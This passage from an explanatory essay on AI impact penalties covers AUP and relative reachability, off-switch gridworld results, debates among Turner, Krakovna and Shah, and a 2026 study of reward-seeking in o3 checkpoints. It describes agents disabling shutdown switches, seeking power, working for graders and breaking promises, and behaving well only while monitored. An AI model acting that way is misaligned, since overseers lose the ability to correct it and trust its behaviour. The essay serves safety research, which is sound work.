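The result may depend on whether an idle agent gets interrupted. If it doesn't, the agent in the inaction baseline is still free to move, so disabling the switch may bring little or no gain relative to that baseline. The result may also depend on whether penalties continue after the interruption. An agent escapes them if shutdown ends the episode, but not if it is left stuck. Both explanations are conjectures.

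The exception limits how far the main result generalises. Counting gains deters an agent from avoiding shutdown when the baseline includes the shutdown, but a designer can't assume that it will for every interruption mechanism. Krakovna acknowledges on AXRP that small test worlds are sometimes too simple to capture the intended concept.

### The cost of penalising gains

Krakovna and colleagues warn that an absolute-change penalty can impede useful change more than a decrease-only penalty. Krakovna had earlier worried that penalising absolute changes might "cripple" an agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. For example, a robot that clears a blocked corridor makes many places easier to reach. An absolute-change penalty would penalise the robot for this improvement, but a decrease-only penalty would not.

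With the inaction baseline, undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting in the conveyor-belt vase world only when it penalised losses alone, but that version disabled the off-switch. None of the combinations that Krakovna and colleagues tested in all four of their worlds passed every one.

Turner and colleagues' standard AUP passed all five of their tests because it combined absolute changes with a stepwise baseline and rollouts. But it still penalises the rescue itself, and Krakovna's more general objection concerns that penalty.

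### Causing an event and preventing it

The objection is that an absolute-change penalty treats causing an event and preventing it as equally bad. In a world with two states, one where a vase is whole and one where it is broken, the agent can reach both states from the first but only the broken state from the second.

| What the agent does | What would happen by default | Losses only | All changes |
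|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | It stays whole | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Saves the vase | It breaks | 0 | 1/2 |

The decrease-only penalty distinguishes the vandal from the rescuer, and the absolute-change penalty doesn't. Krakovna considers this a serious fault, especially for irreversible events.

Her main example is an agent driving a car that would crash if the agent did nothing. AUP treats keeping the car on the road as a high-impact action because it prevents the crash. The penalty grows with the harm the crash would do, so the agent is less willing to prevent a crash that would hurt more people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arriving is worth 1 and that the penalty for staying on the road is 0.1 for each person standing beside it. The agent keeps driving if there are five people, but if there are eleven, the penalty is 1.1 and the agent does better to let the car crash.

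Krakovna also pointed out that the switch in the off-switch gridworld could be either a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The agent can't determine which from the gridworld. An absolute-change penalty produces the right behaviour only if the switch is a signal. The ten-state world has the same ambiguity. If we renamed "off" as "trapped under a fallen shelf", every figure would stay the same, but we would want the agent to avoid that state.

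A crash and a shutdown can both be irreversible events that happen by default and remove the agent's options. If preventing them changes the agent's abilities by the same amounts, every choice of $f$ penalises both interventions equally. Counting gains at half weight, for instance, would halve the penalty for saving the vase, but it would also reduce the ten-state reachability penalty for disabling the switch from 0.9 to 0.5. To treat the two cases differently, a designer has to supply information about which events people want.

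*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* similarly argues that measures which don't distinguish good impact from bad lead to poor behaviour, and that designers still need to specify some notion of value. It adds that AUP makes this distinction possible because it measures differences in value. But AUP takes the absolute value of those differences, which discards their sign, and the sign would only show whether the agent had become more capable, not whether anyone had benefited.

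### Turner's reply

Turner proposed treating a whole car journey as a single action. The agent would switch on a self-driving system, and the penalty would compare the journey with never setting off. Leaving a parked car alone is harmless, so the agent would no longer incur a penalty for preventing a crash at every bend.

Krakovna called this clever but gave several reasons why it might not work. A single penalty for a whole journey makes it harder to identify which part caused the damage. It also fixes the baseline at the moment of departure, so it again penalises the agent for how people react to the car. And a designer may not know in advance when doing nothing will be dangerous.

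Turner agreed that ordinary AUP is too harsh on driving, but doubted that the loss of detail was a serious problem. Turner also argued that AUP doesn't treat causing and preventing events quite alike in practice, because the agent's task should point roughly towards what people want, which favours some effects over others. Shutdown also changes the agent's abilities so much that an AUP agent has a reason to avoid actions that make people more likely to turn it off. Turner called this an approval incentive and thought it was probably strong, but was unsure how far designers could rely on it.

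For the remaining cases, Turner suggested starting the agent in a laboratory, where doing nothing is safe, and gradually raising its permitted impact. Another safeguard, intent verification, would penalise actions that don't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Turner granted that the need for so many safeguards "should indeed give us pause".

The reply is reasonable for an agent that can safely stop at any time. It is weaker for one already driving a car, where the designer has to identify a safe default before the penalty can work. The approval incentive also depends on the agent correctly predicting what would lead people to shut it down.

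Turner also worried about combining absolute changes with relative reachability. If people respond to an agent by doing something new, they may make new states reachable, and the agent would then have a reason to stop them. Krakovna replied that with a stepwise baseline, people's reactions become part of the baseline once the agent has acted. But when the agent chose its action, the rollout would still include those reactions, so the agent would prefer actions that led people to change less. Krakovna thought this was desirable overall. Turner agreed it could be, but feared an agent might restrict people's reactions in advance.

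### A prediction that nobody has tested

Despite this worry, Turner and colleagues later expected relative reachability to pass all five of their tests if it used AUP's stepwise baseline and counted all changes. They inferred this from the results for relative reachability, inaction AUP and decrease-only AUP, and did not run the combined version. Krakovna and colleagues' results support part of the prediction, since their agent left the off-switch alone when relative reachability counted all changes under the inaction baseline. But they did not test that version on the off-switch with the stepwise baseline either.

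Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the original experiment without a new run. It drops the words "we expect" and states that relative reachability "would also pass all five environments", but without new evidence this is still a prediction. On AXRP, Daniel Filan gave a reason for caution about such predictions. While preparing to interview Krakovna, Filan worked through an old example of what relative reachability would do and found that the original answer was completely wrong because it missed part of the definition.

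No later study appears to have repeated the off-switch tests with these penalties. Krakovna and colleagues' capped future-task method should share the weakness of decrease-only relative reachability, but their experiments with it did not include an off-switch. Nayebi's design doesn't rely on its AUP term for shutdown, so it provides no new evidence about whether counting gains is enough.

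## Penalising gains in the agent's own goal, and what stays unmeasured

AUP deters an agent from gaining power only if the gain changes how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals. Turner came to doubt that auxiliary goals would be enough for a far more capable agent, and in 2020 proposed a version of AUP that measures the agent's ability to achieve its own goal instead.

### Why an auxiliary goal can fail

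Turner starts with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is active and 0 otherwise. An agent with more resources can usually stay active for longer, so the ability to stay active is a fairly good stand-in for power. Turner thought that penalising this ability would cover all the classic AI catastrophe scenarios if the penalty compared outcomes after a week instead of one step. The designer wouldn't have to tell the agent anything about human values.

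Power is useful to the agent for achieving its own goal, and the auxiliary goal only serves to measure that power. The agent scores best with a plan that greatly advances its task without changing its measured power, so a capable planner will tend to find such a plan if one exists. Its ability to achieve its own goal can then rise steeply while its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal stays the same.

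The survival goal is also worth at most 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and an agent that is certain to stay on has already reached that maximum. Nothing it acquires after that can raise the measurement. More auxiliary goals would narrow the gap, but the agent would still do best by finding whatever they leave out.

### Turner's four changes

Turner's first change is to use the task reward $R$ as the auxiliary goal. The penalty becomes

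$$\lambda\,\frac{\left|\,Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\,\right|}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The penalty measures the agent's ability to pursue $R$ directly, so the agent can't get better at pursuing $R$ without the measurement rising. The agent maximises the penalised reward $R_{\text{AUP}}$ rather than $R$, but Turner points out that subtracting a penalty can only lower a reward, so $V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s) \leq V^*_R(s)$ in every state. Keeping the agent's ability at $R$ low therefore also limits its ability at the penalised goal. Turner notes that this limit can be loose, because the agent's ability at the penalised goal can still rise until it equals its ability at $R$.

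The next change removes the immediate reward. A Q-value includes the reward for the present action, so the formula above penalises the agent for all the extra reward it earns, including reward that brings no lasting ability. Turner compares only the values of the states that follow:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\left|\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)]\,\right|}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

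Here $s_a$ is the state after action $a$ and $s_\varnothing$ is the state after doing nothing. The agent can now collect as much reward as it likes in the current step, as long as its future prospects stay the same. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if collecting reward one step at a time is safe.

The denominator is still a problem, because it grows as the agent becomes more powerful and so shrinks the penalty when it matters most. Turner also suspected that the last gains are the most dangerous. An agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the best possible result by being more useful to its designers, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. So Turner divides by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step:

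$$\lambda\,\frac{\left|\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)]\,\right|}{V^*_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing.

In the ten-state world, suppose again that the task gives a reward of 1 per step in the room the agent first reaches, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Doing nothing at the start is worth 0, so the old denominator is 0 and the penalty is undefined. The new denominator is 9, the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing. Disabling the switch leads to a state worth 10 instead of 0, so the penalty is $10\lambda/9$, or $1.11\lambda$. If the agent gets two chances to disable the switch, doing nothing at the first leaves it in a state worth 9, and the difference falls from 10 to 1. The denominator falls in proportion, from 9 to 0.9, so the penalty stays at $1.11\lambda$. Rescaling therefore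 handles the delayed shutdown that made the one-step comparison almost useless, without requiring a rollout.

Finally, Turner counts only increases:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\; 0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The redesigned penalty ignores losses in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, because there are no auxiliary goals left to protect and a cautious agent often has to lower its own prospects, for example by using up an opportunity that comes only once. Relative reachability, by contrast, penalises only losses. The redesign also gives up the original purpose of both methods, which was to prevent side effects. An agent that breaks a vase irrelevant to its task incurs no penalty, because its ability to do the task is unchanged.

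The choice of inaction as the penalty's baseline was still arbitrary. Turner expected a randomly selected action to work just as well, provided it didn't systematically help the agent with its task.

### The off-switch check

Turner tried the new formula on Correction, the off-switch gridworld. The earlier model-free version of AUP disabled the switch and completed the level at any coefficient up to 1. The redesigned agent did so only at coefficients up to 0.125, so a much smaller coefficient was enough to make it accept shutdown.

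Under the earlier version, nearly all of the agent's penalty came from reaching the goal. The redesigned version penalises the agent for following the best route to the goal, but not for reaching it.

That makes the result hard to interpret. A threshold of one eighth would fit a reward of 1 reached in about eight steps, each penalised by about $\lambda$. If so, the agent would also abandon an eight-step task at a coefficient of 0.2 in a level with no off-switch. The threshold is far higher in the ten-state world, where a single action secures the reward permanently. The agent incurs a penalty of $1.11\lambda$ once and gains 9, so only a coefficient above 8.1 deters it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the coefficient has to exceed 98. Both thresholds are lower than the 13 and 122 that AUP needs with random auxiliary goals, but they still rise with the agent's horizon.

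### Penalising power or penalising success

Rohin Shah argued that the new term has little to do with power. Take a deterministic world in which reward depends only on the state. If the best action beats doing nothing, its advantage is

$$V^*_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing) = \gamma\left[V^*_R(s_a) - V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\right]$$

The left side is the penalty's denominator, and the bracket on the right is its numerator. The numerator divided by the denominator is $1/\gamma$, so every such step has a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$, however much the agent gains by it.

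Suppose, for instance, that the agent is in a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and it drifts into an adjacent room with no reward unless it acts. It can return in one step. Acting to stay raises its expected future reward from 9 to 10, whereas disabling an off-switch raises it from 0 to 10. Both actions have a penalty of $1.11\lambda$.

Shah added up these penalties and concluded that they are infinite, so an agent could never settle into its optimal policy. That sum omits the discount on later penalties. With it, the total is $\lambda/(\gamma(1-\gamma))$, about $11\lambda$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, and a large enough task reward can outweigh it. But Shah's main point depends only on the fixed penalty per step, which discourages the agent from doing as well as it can. Shah compared this effect to satisficing (accepting any result that is good enough) and quantilisation (choosing at random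 among the better actions instead of taking the best).

Shah then replaced the unusual denominator with a constant, to see whether it alone was to blame. If a no-op leaves the world exactly as it is and the agent never does worse than a no-op, the penalties at successive steps mostly cancel. Apart from a constant, the agent then maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[R(s_t) - k\,V^*_R(s_t)\right], \qquad k = \frac{\lambda(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

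The agent therefore incurs a penalty proportional to how good its state is for its task. A state can be good because it gives the agent power, but also because it is closer to the goal. An agent that moves from five steps away from its goal to four raises its state's value from 0.59 to 0.66 without gaining any power in the ordinary sense.

Turner intended some of this, since the rescaling was meant to penalise an agent for staying close to its optimal policy. Turner left open whether that would produce suitably mild behaviour in complex environments. But the rescaling is hard to reconcile with Turner's method for choosing the coefficient, which was to lower it gradually from a high value, as Krakovna also suggested. Lowering the coefficient this way is safe if catastrophic plans incur, say, ten times the penalty of the most impactful reasonable plan. When each optimal step has the same penalty,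 a catastrophic plan reaches ten times the total only by taking about ten times as many steps.

Shah also objected to the idea behind the formula, saying that "optimise for this goal without becoming more able to optimise for it" had no clear meaning, unless it meant being short-sighted. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager who has to make many paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also distinguished an agent that makes ten paperclips a day from one that makes the same number while controlling a conglomerate that could make millions.

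Shah replied that the manager understands the instruction only because it names what is forbidden. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that produces fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them. The conglomerate example shows that power and output can differ, but it doesn't provide a rule for separating them when the agent's work is to build an ability, as in medical research.

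### Whose ability needs protecting

Krakovna objected to basing the penalty on the agent's own goal. An impact penalty is needed only when the agent's reward fails to capture what people want, and in that case the agent's ability to pursue that reward is a poor measure of what people stand to lose. Random goals at least have a fair chance of covering outcomes that matter to someone. In Krakovna's example, an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic. The redesigned penalty doesn't count the pandemic, because it doesn't make the AI any better at designing viruses, but it does penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks, because that improves its designs.

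Turner's reply rests on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, the claim that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power. If that is right, an agent with no reason to gain power has little reason to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goal. Turner agreed that the redesign was "wildly inappropriate" for avoiding ordinary side effects, as in SafeLife, and intended it only for superintelligent systems. Krakovna wasn't convinced of the conjecture, because pandemics and accidental nuclear war don't require anyone to take over the world.

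Krakovna also proposed a better test, in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A useful penalty should, at some coefficient, lead the agent to put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world. A penalty that only opposes the task reward would switch the agent between taking over the world and doing nothing as the coefficient changed. The Correction environment can't distinguish these two kinds of penalty, because its agent can't finish the task without disabling the off-switch.

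### Power the agent always had

Another objection applies to any attempt to penalise gains in power. An optimal agent that knows exactly how the world works already knows, before it acts, what it will do and how much reward it will get. Carrying out the plan gives it nothing it didn't expect, so it is unclear in what sense it has gained power.

Shah made this point about deterministic worlds, and another participant in the discussion extended it to chance. Under an optimal policy,

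$$V^*_R(s) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s')\right]$$

An outcome may be better or worse than the agent expected, but on average the agent's prospects change only by the reward it has collected and the passage of time. At the start of the ten-state world, the agent's task is worth 9 because the agent is going to disable the switch. Afterwards it is in a room worth 10, and a value of 10 one step later is worth 9 now.

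The objection defeats a penalty that compares the agent's prospects with its own earlier expectations. AUP instead compares them with what they would be if the agent did nothing, which gives a gain of 10 in the ten-state world. The agent therefore gains power only relative to something it isn't going to do. Shah accepted that this avoids the problem but saw a drawback, that the comparison relies on a deliberately worse forecast than the one the agent has. Shah therefore preferred auxiliary goals. Even an agent that knows its own plans perfectly isn't following the best policy for those goals, so its ability to pursue them does change as it acts.

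### The problem that survived

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that the penalty measures only the agent's own ability, which may be a poor guide to how much influence its actions have brought about. Turner basically agreed, but didn't expect the problem to be fatal. People had often said that some problem doomed AUP, and in Turner's experience a design change had usually fixed it. But Turner conceded that none of the four changes had fixed this one, which was some evidence that it was harder than the rest.

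### Turner's doubts about using impact measures

In 2019, before Turner proposed the redesign, Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research but predicted that impact measures would probably contribute little to the core problems of AI alignment. In response, Turner posted a public question, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, asking critics for their reasons and offering several as well.

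A penalty takes time to implement and computing power to run, and starting with a cautious agent and slowly relaxing the penalty takes longer still, so developers in a race have a motive to skip the penalty. Problems could remain even if the method works. Impact measures would be most useful if people could build powerful AI but not align it. Everyone would then have to keep using them, and the first developer to set the coefficient too low, or to drop the penalty, could undo everyone else's caution.

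The same page quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who doubted that the likely disasters involve unexpectedly large impacts. He expected AI to make the world faster and more complicated until people could no longer steer it. People would want AI to help them through this by negotiating agreements or improving institutions, and that help would itself have a large impact. Limiting impact makes most sense if everyone has agreed not to transform the world and fears doing so by accident, a situation he thought unlikely.

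Turner still had these doubts at the end of the 2020 series of posts. Turner gave a 70% chance that the catastrophic convergence conjecture was true and, if it was, an 85% chance that the idea of penalising power gain would prevent catastrophe, but put the chance that any simple formula could do this at 25%. Turner was "not that excited" about restraining advanced systems with impact measures and valued the research mainly for making people less confused about power and incentives.

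### If reward is not the agent's goal

The posts on AUP now open with a notice in which Turner makes the same criticism he makes of the power-seeking theorems, that a reward function doesn't specify a trained agent's goal. This is especially damaging to the redesign, because Turner's case for measuring $R$ was that designers know the agent's goal, since they wrote it. If training gives the agent some other goal, $R$ is just another proxy for it, and the agent's ability to achieve that goal can again rise while the measurement doesn't change.

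Researchers disagree about how often that happens. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking somewhat more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. How far the two copies' code differed in the graders'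 favour measured how much the model was working for the grader. This gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero.

In a second test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more at a late checkpoint than at an early one. None of these models had an impact penalty. A model like the late checkpoints might respect such a penalty while it believed a grader was applying it, but Højmark and colleagues warn that such good behaviour could fail once the model realises that nobody is monitoring it.
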